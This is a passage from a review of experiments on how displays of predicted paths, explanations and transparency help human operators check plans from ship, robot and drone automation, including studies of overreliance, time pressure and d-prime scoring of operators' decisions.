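Fok and Weld apply the same arithmetic to two people helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82%, and the person who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%. If a planner is right 90% of the time, an operator with *h* at 80% would reach 98%. If the check takes up most of her minute and *h* falls to 30%, she would reach 93%. A quick check therefore saves time on sound plans and also leaves the operator time to replace bad ones.

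### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea that people check an AI's answers when checking takes little effort. They asked people recruited online which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepted. Chen and colleagues call accepting a wrong answer "misuse".

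In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the drawn route went through a wall. Some people worked on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, and others on 50 by 50 mazes. The second study added 170 people who got the route in words beside the maze ("left, left, up, right, down..."). Another study, with 114 people, varied the bonus for a correct answer between 1 cent and 50 cents.

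| Comparison | Maze size | Difference in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, minus drawn route | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Answer only, minus drawn route | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Answer only, minus drawn route | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written route, minus drawn route | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written route, minus drawn route | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
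| Low bonus, minus high bonus | 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The differences are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. A positive number means people accepted more wrong answers in the first condition named. The drawn route clearly helped only in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided. In the small mazes, people could find the exit nearly as easily as they could check the line. The written route did worse than the drawn one in both sizes compared, and in a further analysis it was no different from having no route.

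That last result is a very direct comparison of picture and text. Both contained the same steps, making them informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, and differed only in how hard they were to follow. People caught more errors with the drawing. There are two reasons for caution. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random, but took the drawn-route group from the first study and recruited the written-route group separately. Also, a long string of lefts and rights is an especially poor way to use text. Nobody would describe a ship's turn that way, and "turn to 030 and pass astern of the tanker" might have done much better.

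An exploratory study went further by marking the error. In one version the drawn route stopped at the wall it should not have crossed, and in another it continued past it in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer, but each had only three to catch, so the result rests on at most 45 decisions. The larger problem is that the software could color the route only because it had the location of the AI's error. A ship's planner that detected a shoal on its path would normally choose another path. A separate program could instead check the path against its own chart and color any unsafe stretch, which seems a better use of the finding.

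In the final study, 76 people chose between working with and without the AI's explanation at different rates of pay. They gave up about 19 more credits, out of 100, for the drawn route than for the written one. They therefore preferred the display that also helped them catch errors, though this may not hold in general.

The mazes are a favorable case for drawing because every wrong answer showed a line crossing a wall on the screen. The result should carry over to a predicted path that crosses charted land. It doesn't apply when the sensors have missed a small boat, because the line then seems to cross open water. The participants also had little at stake, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not describe any deadline.

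### Showing that several craft will not collide

When several craft move at once, a single picture can make a safe plan look unsafe if their paths cross. In *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) propose splitting the plan into stages and drawing each one separately, so that no paths cross within a picture. A supervisor then only has to check that the lines stay apart. Almagor and Lahijanian also considered video, but thought an observer would have trouble ruling out a collision unless the video ran very slowly.

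Two robots move on a grid whose squares are written as (column, row). Robot A travels east along row 3, and robot B travels north along column 3. If both left at once, they would meet in square (3, 3) at moment 3, so the planner makes B wait for two moves.

| Moment | Robot A | Robot B | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (3, 1), waiting | 1 |
| 3 | **(3, 3)** | (3, 1), waiting | 1 |
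| 4 | (4, 3) | (3, 2) | 1 |
| 5 | (5, 3) | **(3, 3)** | 2 |
| 6 | (6, 3) | (3, 4) | 2 |

If both paths are drawn in one picture, they cross at (3, 3) and the robots seem to collide there. The method instead adds both robots' moves to the first picture, from the start, until one robot enters a square that the other has already used in that picture. This happens at moment 5, so the first picture ends at moment 4 and a second begins. The lines don't cross in either picture. In the first, A's line runs along row 3 and B's stops just below it. In the second, A is already to the east when B goes up through row 3.

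Splitting the plan so that each picture covers as much of it as possible gives the fewest pictures. No other split can end its first picture later, and the same is true of every picture after that. A computer can find this split quickly for an existing plan.

The grid version has a small gap, because neither picture shows the move between the last moment of one and the first moment of the next. Two robots in neighboring squares could collide by swapping places during that move, and neither picture would show it. The planner rules out such swaps, but a supervisor who wants to check for herself must compare the robots' positions at the end of one picture with those at the start of the next. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) adapts the method to robots that move continuously and closes the gap by starting each stage at the exact moment the last one ended.

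For the worked crossing, the method would show the first 23 minutes of the sound turn in one picture and the rest in another, with no lines crossing in either. But it would give the same two clean pictures if the other ship were actually doing 6 knots. She would then pass the crossing point after about 17 minutes, still ahead of one's own ship, and the CPA would be only 0.41 miles. Lines that don't touch prove only that two points don't collide, which is enough for small robots in a warehouse but far from enough for ships. Kottinger and colleagues say that the method extends easily to robots with a shape. If the planner drew each ship as a disc half a mile in radius and used the correct speed, the picture would expose the bad pass, because the discs would overlap however finely the planner divided the time.

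Some plans need many pictures. If three robots follow each other closely down a corridor ten squares long, they finish in roughly 13 moves, but each keeps entering squares that another has just left, so nearly every move needs its own picture. If each robot waits for the one ahead to finish, three pictures are enough, but the plan takes about 30 moves. A plan for ships following each other closely up a channel would also need many pictures.

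A planner can also look for plans that need fewer pictures. Almagor and Lahijanian tried this on standard test maps and found that such plans were often only slightly longer. In a continuous example with three robots, the shortest plan had a length of 23.5 and needed eight pictures, while a plan of length 25.5 needed only two. The increase was larger on a map of small rooms, where going from two pictures to one lengthened a four-robot plan from 20 moves to 31. Finding such plans is hard for a computer even with two robots. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) describes a faster search that takes about as long as an ordinary planner but may miss a plan that exists.

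Display designers usually don't consider whether a craft should take a slightly worse route because a person can check it more easily. Where a supervisor must approve every plan, a route two units longer seems reasonable if it means six fewer pictures to check.

None of these tests involved people. The claim that supervisors can check the pictures quickly rests on evidence from vision research that the brain picks out crossing lines at a very early stage. A supervisor would therefore probably notice a crossing in one clean picture, but that research doesn't establish how long she would take to check four pictures with eight robots in each, or whether she would look at the fourth as carefully as the first. For drones, which also move up and down, Almagor and Lahijanian suggest drawing each stage from a viewpoint where the lines don't cross, but they leave finding such a viewpoint to later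 work.

### What a deadline changes

Under the cost-benefit account behind the maze experiments, time pressure could either strengthen the case for pictures or undo it. If checking a written plan takes 50 seconds and checking a drawn one takes 15, a one-minute limit makes the drawing far more valuable. But if the operator can't spare even 15 seconds, she may accept whatever she sees, and a neat line may be easier to accept than a paragraph.

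The evidence on speed is thin. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey) cites 1991 work by Shekhar and colleagues, in which operators in fast-changing scenarios responded about three times as fast to icons as to letters and numbers. This supports replacing a label with a symbol, but recognizing a symbol is a much smaller task than judging a maneuver.

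Daronnat and colleagues ran an experiment with 180 people in a fast game. Three missiles appeared every four or five seconds, and players had to shoot down the ones heading for cities. Each of six groups saw a different overlay. One showed the missiles' predicted paths. Another showed a software agent's plan as lines linking the targets in the order it would aim at them.

Players who saw the drawn plan did worst. When they aimed for themselves with only the overlay to help, they hit 59% of the dangerous missiles, compared with 67% to 74% in the other five groups. This was 9 points lower than in their own session without help, while players who saw the missiles' predicted paths improved by 3 points. When the agent did the aiming, players who saw its plan took control less than those in three of the other groups, even though the agent was wrong in 20% of its decisions.

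This result may not apply to checking proposed maneuvers, because the players were shooting continuously, with no proposal to approve or reject, and lines between targets are not much like a ship's track. The paper's discussion also contradicts its abstract about whether overlays that recommended an action helped more than those that only informed. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that drawing a plan must help people in a hurry. Showing where the hazards are going may be more useful than showing the system's planned response to them. On a ship's display, that would be a reason to draw the other vessels' ghosts before one's own.

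Other experiments have varied the time available without comparing formats. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, with or without automated advice. The shorter limit hurt performance with or without advice when the advice came before the inspection, but it hurt only people without advice when the advice came afterwards. Time pressure did not make people use the advice better in either case, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful, so the ranking from the untimed mazes may not hold under a deadline.

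The maze experiments compared drawn and written routes without a deadline, and the experiments with time pressure did not make that comparison. A proper test would show operators the same maneuvers as a drawing, a well-written sentence, or both, and give them a minute to answer. Some of the maneuvers would be unsafe, and the test would need to count both the safe ones operators rejected and the unsafe ones they accepted.

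### What to put into words

A predicted path doesn't show which rule applies, and the operator needs to know the rule to check the path. A line bending to starboard fits both a head-on meeting and a crossing in which her own ship must give way. She should expect the other ship to turn to starboard too if they are meeting head-on, but to hold its course and speed if they are crossing. The same line may therefore be safe in one situation and pass too close in the other. The letters "HO" (head-on) beside the other vessel tell her which rule applies in less space than a drawing would.

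A drawn path also leaves out why the system rejected the alternatives. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four specialists who use planning software for warehouses, mines and computer games, and collected questionnaires from ten more experts. People would still ask many of the questions they gathered while looking at a clear path, such as why a robot waited where it did, why it took one route when they expected another, and why the plan is the best one.

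The answers often involved things that weren't visible, such as one robot's higher priority, an earlier delay that had spread from robot to robot, or a fast planner that doesn't guarantee the best route. In one example explanation that Brandao and colleagues showed the experts, two routes scored the same and the planner had picked one by chance. An operator would want to know that, because it means she can switch to the other route without losing anything. But the participants were mostly thinking about debugging and tuning the software, and someone with a minute to decide will have fewer questions. One interviewee also thought that where people work alongside robots, making the robots move as people expect was more urgent than providing explanations.

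Missed hazards are a harder problem, because neither a predicted-path display nor text can warn the operator about a boat that the system hasn't detected. Text can report a known limit, such as "Camera blind in fog, radar only" or "No depth data for this area", which tells the operator where to look for herself. To find the boat, she needs a source that doesn't depend on the planner's list of vessels, such as the unprocessed radar picture or a camera view.

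For the worked crossing, a useful message might be: "Crossing vessel to starboard, we give way. Slowing to 6 knots also clears, by 1.8 miles." It gives the rule and the main alternative, and leaves the geometry to the chart. The operator can check the first statement by looking at the other ship and the second with a trial maneuver. "This is the safest available maneuver" is shorter, but the operator has no way to check it. Checking matters because, in several studies cited by Fok and Weld, the mere presence of an explanation made people trust an AI more, whether or not it was right.

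Speech would let her keep her eyes on the chart while she hears the reason. It works well for one short sentence, such as the rule, but poorly for numbers, since she can't glance back at a spoken figure. It also competes with the radio and alarms, and someone supervising several ships would need to hear which ship the message is about.

Added text takes time to read. When van de Merwe and colleagues tested their layered radar display, people took longer to understand a situation if the screen showed the system's reasoning. Jose and colleagues still put a contrastive explanation beside the predicted path, since a navigator who wonders why the ship isn't slowing down may take longer to work out the answer than to read it. A sensible display for a one-minute decision shows the path, the ghosts and the rule at once, and keeps the rejected alternative one key press away.

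## Experiments on understanding, workload and speed

An operator who sees the system's reasons only when she asks for them saves time but may understand the plan less well. To measure both effects, researchers show people the same plans on several versions of a display, question them about the traffic and the system's next move, time their answers and ask how hard they had to work.

None of these measures directly tests how well people validate plans, because a person can understand a bad plan perfectly. If the other ship in the worked crossing is really doing 6 knots, the ships would pass only 0.41 miles apart. Yet an operator who reports that her own ship will turn 30 degrees to starboard and pass behind the other has read the display correctly and would get full marks. She has to understand the maneuver to judge it sensibly, but a high score for understanding doesn't show whether she would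 have stopped it.

### Adding reasons to a path

The experiment closest to the operator's job tested the layered radar display. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues reported how 34 navigators interpreted an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity. The display's four levels of transparency varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

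Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared a pool of 70 situations for the study, covering head-on meetings, crossings and overtaking, as well as some with no risk of collision. In the simple situations, the navigators' own ship could turn in any direction. In the complex ones, an obstacle such as a buoy ruled out some turns. Two independent navigators then judged whether the ship was on a collision course, what kind of encounter it was and what the ship had to do. The researchers used any disagreements to improve the set. They never put the ship in conflict with more than one vessel at a time, so even the complex situations were simpler than those in a busy strait can be.

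More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their mental workload. However, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed the navigators down at every level of transparency. The one exception was level 2 awareness (here, how well the navigators understood the system's reasoning), where greater transparency canceled out the effect of complex traffic.

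Navigators in the experiment probably saw the predicted path in every condition. In the design that van de Merwe and colleagues published while they were still planning the study, even the barest version of the screen draws the planned track. The speed result also suggests this, because navigators could hardly have understood the planned actions faster without the reasoning unless the display showed those actions in both cases. If so, the experiment measured the effect of adding reasons and sensor data to a path, and it can't show how the same navigators would have done without one.

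The gain in level 2 awareness may also mean less than it seems, because people will naturally explain a turn better when the explanation is on the screen. This helps an operator who needs the reason, but she could read a wrong reason off the display just as easily. If the system misclassifies a crossing as a head-on meeting and labels the other vessel "HO", an operator who repeats the label understands the system's reasoning but is wrong about the traffic.

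The steady workload and the longer times may be connected. Without a time limit, an operator can handle extra information by taking longer instead of working harder. An operator with a one-minute limit has less room to do this, so the size of the delay matters. Three extra seconds would be worth it to know why the ship is turning, but 20 would use up a third of the minute. Van de Merwe and colleagues urge developers to take care when extending transparency to time-critical applications. The failure to find a rise in workload among 34 people also does not rule out a small one.

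*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's thesis, reports that the experiment found effects on situation awareness and task performance, but not on workload. Showing the reasoning slowed participants down, so the effects on performance were not all improvements.

People were slower in complex traffic whatever the display showed. This is discouraging for remote control rooms, because a system is more likely to need help where obstacles limit its choices than in open water.

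### Taking the path away

To find out what a path contributes, an experiment needs a group of people who don't see one. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) included such a group in a study of a robot arm. The 27 participants used a game controller to steer the arm and pick up four objects from a table, while software guessed which object the person wanted and helped steer toward it. Everyone wore an augmented-reality headset, which draws computer graphics over the wearer's view of the room.

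One group saw no graphics about the software's plan. Another saw a sphere around the object the software had picked as its target. The last group saw the sphere and copies of the robot's gripper at points along its planned path. These copies resemble a ghost trajectory, but they didn't show when the gripper would reach each point.

The robot's movement was a weighted mixture of two commands:

command = α × software's command + (1 − α) × person's command

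Each person first steered without help (α = 0) and then used three levels of assistance in random order, with α set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.99, the software had almost full control. At 0.25, the robot moved at only a quarter of the speed the software commanded if the person let go of the controls.

Brooks and Szafir measured how much of each successful movement people left to the software and asked them to rate how predictable and usable the system was.

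| Average result | No graphics | Target only | Target and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement without human input | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Rated predictability (1 to 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Rated usability (0 to 100) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 |

Marking only the target changed almost nothing. Adding the path significantly increased the share of the movement that people left to the software (p = 0.010 compared with no graphics) and their ratings of its predictability (p = 0.031). Usability also rose on average, but not significantly (p = 0.18).

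The path may have helped because an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before reaching it, such as when a joint has reached its limit. Someone who sees only the target may think that the software has guessed wrong. The 30-degree turn in the worked crossing could cause similar confusion, because the ship turns toward the side the other vessel is coming from. An operator who knows only that the ship is "avoiding the crossing vessel" may well wonder why it is turning that way.

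This is the clearest evidence here that a drawn path does something that a statement of the goal doesn't. But the study was small, with 27 people divided among three groups. No group saw the path without the target, so the two might work only in combination. Brooks and Szafir also measured predictability by having people rate whether they understood the robot's movements and found them predictable. They did not stop the robot and ask where it would go next, so some people may have felt they could predict its movements when they couldn't.

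The study provides even less evidence about validation. A person who takes her hands off the controls has accepted the software's help, which is right only if the help is good. It usually was, because an expert had demonstrated the grasps that the software aimed for. The software could still pick the wrong object, and the sphere would have shown it, but the published results don't report those cases separately. The measure of acceptance also left out failed grasps. The number of failures did not differ significantly between the groups, so people who relied more on the software did not obviously fail more often.

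Brooks and Szafir cite two related results. Rosen and colleagues found that people understood a robot arm's future movement better when they saw its path in a headset than on a flat display. That supports drawing the path in three dimensions, which matters more for an arm than for a ship. Zolotas and Demiris found that people drove a powered wheelchair that helped them avoid obstacles better when they saw explanations in a headset. The graphics showed the information that the wheelchair's software used for planning, so the benefit can't be attributed to a path alone.

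### Knowing more and doing less

Leaving the movement to the software counted as a success in the robot experiment, but on a ship it may be a warning sign. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested several transparency layers in simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of what a collision avoidance system was doing.

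The researchers measured situation awareness with a standard method, the situation awareness global assessment technique. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the screens and asks questions, such as where the other ships are, what they are doing and where they will be in a few minutes. The answers show what people know, which may differ from what they think they know.

The participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness (projection), which is encouraging for predicted paths. But the layers did not improve awareness evenly across the three levels, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. Madsen and colleagues conclude that designers must balance how much information the screen shows against how much a person can take in.

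An uneven result could occur if the display shifts people's attention. An operator who studies where the system expects everyone to be in 12 minutes has less time to look at where they are now. A layer could then raise her score on projection and lower it on perception, and she would be relying on a forecast whose starting point she hadn't checked. The experiment does not establish this explanation, but it would be worth testing because a predicted path hides errors in its starting data.

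The method of measurement may also bias the results in two opposite directions. Hiding the screens makes the questions a test of memory, but an operator with a predicted path display can look up the future position instead of remembering it, so the method may understate the display's benefit. On the other hand, people who expect to be questioned probably watch more closely than someone in the fourth hour of a quiet shift.

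A passive decision can be the right one. *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a set of presentation slides, lists "refrain from intervention when necessary" alongside better level 3 awareness. An operator who sees that the ship is about to make a sound turn should leave it alone, and a display that stops her from interfering is working as it should. But if people intervene less, they may have understood the plans and agreed with them, or they may have stopped checking. Researchers can tell which only by including plans they know to be bad and seeing whether people leave those alone too.

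Passivity is most dangerous where silence counts as consent, and a display that people like could encourage it.

### Showing where the other ships are going

The missile game described earlier gave some reason to draw the hazards' paths before the system's own plan. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, came close to testing this at sea. They gave navigators an electronic chart that showed other ships' planned routes. Each ship broadcast its next seven waypoints, the points that define its route. A second function used the routes and the ships' current speeds to calculate where two ships would be closest.

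Twenty-four experienced navigators took part, using bridge simulators in Sweden and the United Kingdom. They worked through six scenarios, each with three ships and lasting about half an hour. They had the shared routes available in half of the runs. Every navigator steered a ship and chose their own maneuvers, without proposals from an automated system.

Shared routes revealed a danger in one scenario and could have misled navigators in another. South of the Isle of Wight, radar tracking alone gave no sign of a close pass, but the planned routes showed all three ships meeting at the same point. A straight-line prediction would have missed the danger because it doesn't account for upcoming turns. In the Dover Strait, the routes showed no ships passing close to each other if they all kept to their plans. A navigator could reasonably conclude that no action was needed, although doing nothing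 might break the COLREGs.

The navigators liked the routes. They used them whenever they were available, and in 68 of 71 questionnaires they said that the routes had improved their situation awareness. In 48 of the 71 they said that they had based a decision on them. Their actual maneuvers were a mixed picture:

| | Without routes | With routes |
|---|---|---|
| **All scenarios** | | |
| Average distance when acting (nautical miles) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
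| Average CPA after acting (nautical miles) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 2 | 11 |
| **Crossings in more open water** | | |
| Average distance when acting (nautical miles) | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Average CPA after acting (nautical miles) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 2 | 8 |

With the routes displayed, the navigators acted slightly earlier and left slightly more room, but they broke the rules eleven times, compared with twice without the routes. None of the breaches led to a collision. Aylward and colleagues did not have enough data for statistical tests, and three navigators shared each run, so one misunderstanding between them could have produced more than one breach. The difference is still large, though nearly all the navigators thought the display had helped them.

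The definition of a breach probably doesn't explain the difference. Aylward and colleagues counted a breach of the COLREGs only if the ships were within 3.5 miles and less than 12 minutes from their closest approach. Acting earlier with the routes would put more actions outside those limits, which should have lowered the count. However, the definition included maneuvers that the ships had agreed by radio, and the researchers did not analyze the radio traffic, so some of the breaches may have been sensible arrangements between navigators who could see each other's plans.

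Another possibility is that knowing another ship's route makes a rule seem unnecessary. A navigator who must give way to a ship on her starboard side may see from its route that it plans to turn off before they meet, and carry on. If the other ship then stays on its present course, she will be late in giving way. A route is only a plan, and it remains on everyone's chart if the crew departs from it without updating the broadcast. Fourteen of the 24 navigators rated the risk of relying too much on the routes as high or extremely high, but 17 trusted the routes most of the time or always. The same number thought that navigators were likely to rely more on the chart, and less on radar and looking out of the window, when judging the risk of collision.

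These results weaken the suggestion that showing the hazards' paths is the safer choice for a supervisor's display. Other ships' planned routes give the operator better information about their turns than straight lines would, but they could also lead her to accept a proposal that depends on every ship following its announced route. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because its navigators had no proposals to accept.

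### Maneuver guidance for drone pilots

Drone pilots have the same problem, and researchers have compared more kinds of display for them. A pilot on the ground can't watch for other aircraft from a cockpit, so the drone needs sensors and software to detect them and help avoid them.

*Detect and Avoid (DAA) Automation Maneuver Study*, a 2017 US Air Force report by Bartik, Darrah and colleagues, summarizes three earlier experiments on displays for pilots. Friedman-Berg, Rein and Racine compared displays with four levels of information. The version that colored other aircraft by threat and drew lines showing 30 seconds of predicted movement led to significantly fewer near mid-air collisions than the simpler ones. Bell compared a basic display with two that showed areas to avoid and information about the closest point of approach. Aircraft came too close equally often with all three, but stayed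 too close for longer with the basic display. Fern and colleagues at NASA found that pilots responded faster when the display included additional traffic information and maneuver guidance.

The Friedman-Berg result is about the best support here for drawing predicted movement, because it is based on near collisions rather than ratings. But the colors and lines were shown together, so either could have produced the result. The NASA displays also combined maneuver guidance with other information. In all three experiments, as in Warner's, people were steering the craft themselves rather than checking a machine's plan.

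Bartik and colleagues' own experiment came closer, because the software took control and made its own maneuver to avoid traffic if the pilot did not act in time. Twenty-two pilots flew a simulated drone through traffic while handling routine status tasks, and had to stay "well clear" of other aircraft by keeping a set separation. The software tested possible two-step maneuvers, such as a turn followed by a climb.

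The pilots used three displays, all of them forms of constraint display:

- The first had a colored arc of headings and a scale of heights. Green meant no conflict, yellow a predicted loss of the required separation, and red a predicted near collision.
- The second showed separate headings and heights as colored dots and arrows. A yellow center warned that the first step was safe but the second would bring the drone too close, and the pilot could click to see the second step in detail.
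- The third was a view from the cockpit with a grid of colored squares, each standing for a combination of heading and height.

Pilots did not do better with the second and third displays, which showed more of how the software worked, although the researchers had expected them to. Pilots lost the required separation in 13.6% of the 132 trials (about 18), and the three displays did not differ significantly. The pilots also did not clearly prefer one display. With so few failures, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Each trial lasted six minutes and involved one or two other aircraft, so the task may have been too easy to show any advantage of the richer displays.

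The result doesn't count for or against predicted paths, because all three displays included a simple one. When the software was taking over, each display showed a countdown and a line from the drone's nose indicating what the software was about to do. Bartik and colleagues suggest that these shared features may have given pilots enough information to mask any differences between the displays.

The pilots' comments are more informative than the scores. Most of the pilots rated the countdown and the other takeover features as extremely useful. But when asked what was missing, they said they wanted to know which maneuver the software was going to make, as well as when it would take over. They also wanted a button to carry out that maneuver before the countdown ended, so in effect they asked for a proposed maneuver that they could approve. The line from the nose evidently did not give them what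 they needed, perhaps because it appeared too late or showed too little about a two-step maneuver.

The pilots had good reason to want the button, because the software acted later than they did, even though it turned or climbed in the same direction in five of the six traffic encounters. One pilot wrote that it made good decisions, "just not timely". When Bartik and colleagues let it act earlier, the drone lost the required separation about as often but spent less time too close to the other aircraft.

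A test of how well pilots check proposals can mislead if the software usually proposes what the pilot would have done anyway. She can approve such proposals quickly by comparing them with her own plan, so she may seem to check well even though none of them was difficult to check. An unusual maneuver, such as the turn to port in Johansen and colleagues' simulation, would be a harder test because she has to work out whether the unexpected plan is wrong or just different.

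### What the wider research adds

These experiments belong to a larger body of work on transparency, most of which doesn't involve drawn paths. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 studies from safety-critical fields. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites that review and another by Bhaskara and colleagues as concluding that transparency generally helps people and automation work together.

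Pharmer and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

The meta-analysis found a gain in speed, whereas the navigators took longer when they saw the system's reasoning. The difference may come from the kind of transparency used. Some experiments in the meta-analysis showed people the raw data behind the advice, some gave the system's confidence in its answer, and some explained before the task how the system worked. Operators have to read a table of reasons beside the radar picture while they are deciding, but an explanation given in advance adds no time to the decision. This suggests teaching operators beforehand how the planner weighs distance against rules, and using the screen only for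 information specific to the current maneuver. Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments, which included some faulty advice, fit this idea. An explanation in the instructions helped people use a collision-avoidance aid, but confidence ratings shown during the task did not.

The benefit may also depend on how much the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on operating a plant. Transparency helped in the first two, in which automation controlled individual components, but the benefit did not reappear in the third, in which automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays. An autonomous ship's planner is more like the third case because it chooses and carries out maneuvers, so the operator has to follow a series of decisions as well as the state of a machine.

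A result that combines higher accuracy with greater dependence needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals, 90 of them sound, and two operators check them using different displays. The first operator approves everything, so she is right 90 times but catches none of the bad plans. The second approves 80 of the sound plans and rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones, so she is right 88 times. The first display scores higher on both accuracy and dependence, although the second operator stopped eight bad maneuvers while delaying ten good ones.

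## Experiments in which some proposed plans are wrong

To test whether a display helps operators validate plans, researchers have to include some plans they know are wrong and count how many of the wrong ones operators reject. If every plan were sound, an operator who approved everything would get a perfect score. The experiment also needs sound plans, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every bad one.

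### Scoring the judgments

An operator should reject a high share of bad plans and a low share of good ones. An experiment should report both rates, because she can improve the first just by rejecting more plans and the second just by rejecting fewer.

Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It comes from signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues used to sort the operator's answers. The theory assumes that each plan gives the operator an impression of how bad it is, and that she rejects the plan if this impression is stronger than some cutoff. Bad plans give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations:

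d′ = z(share of bad plans rejected) − z(share of good plans rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means she rejects good and bad plans equally often and so can't tell them apart.

Response bias describes where she sets the cutoff. A common measure is

c = −½ × [z(share of bad plans rejected) + z(share of good plans rejected)]

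A positive criterion c means the operator leans toward approving plans, and a negative c means she leans toward rejecting them. Automation bias can affect either c or sensitivity, d′. An operator who approves plans when she is unsure has a high c, while one who approves or rejects plans without looking at them has a d′ of about zero.

Suppose operators judge 20 bad plans and 80 good ones with each of two displays:

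| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans rejected, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| Good plans rejected, out of 80 | 8 (10%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.71 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Bad plans let through | 8 | 12 |

Display B does better on both accuracy and sensitivity, but its operators let through 12 bad plans, compared with 8 for display A. If letting a bad plan through does k times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the total harm is 8k + 8 with display A and 12k + 2 with display B, so display A is better when k is above 1.5. For a ship, k is probably far higher, because letting a bad plan through can cause a collision, while rejecting a good one usually causes a delay.

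Under the same model, display B's higher sensitivity means that its operators would catch about 13 of the 20 bad plans if they rejected 10% of the good ones, as display A's operators do. Their problem may therefore be their cutoff for rejecting a plan, which training might change without a new display.

The proportion of bad plans can also affect how often people catch them. Suppose only one plan in 1,000 is bad in actual use and display A's rates stay the same. An operator who judges 1,000 plans would reject about 100 good ones and have a 60% chance of catching the bad one. After dozens of needless rejections, she would probably become less willing to reject any plan. An experiment in which a fifth of the plans are bad may therefore overstate the share of bad plans that operators would catch in practice.

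People in these experiments usually judge only a few bad plans each, which makes d′ unreliable for any one person. Someone who rejects all four bad plans has a rejection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate before calculating d′. They also have to decide which plans count as bad. A course that leads to a collision is easy to classify, but in one small ship study half the proposals were suboptimal, which leaves more room for disagreement.

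### A poor route on a weather map

One of the best tests of a faulty path drawn on a map is more than 30 years old. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. All the pilots used a map showing the weather, the aircraft and up to four possible routes, with the fuel and arrival time for each. What differed was how much the computer proposed:

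- Ten pilots sketched their own routes, clicking from one waypoint to the next.
- Ten could also tell the computer how much turbulence and rain they would accept, and ask it for the shortest route within those limits.
- Ten had both of these tools, but the computer also drew them a route at the start, without their asking.

In the third of four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's initial route went east, between two severe thunderstorm cells that could have grown and merged. A route to the west was better. The software counted the gap between the cells as clear because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

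| Number of pilots, out of 10 | Sketching only | Could ask the computer | Shown a route at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route, close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took the slower route, to the south | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the computer's poor route, to the east | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: plotted routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

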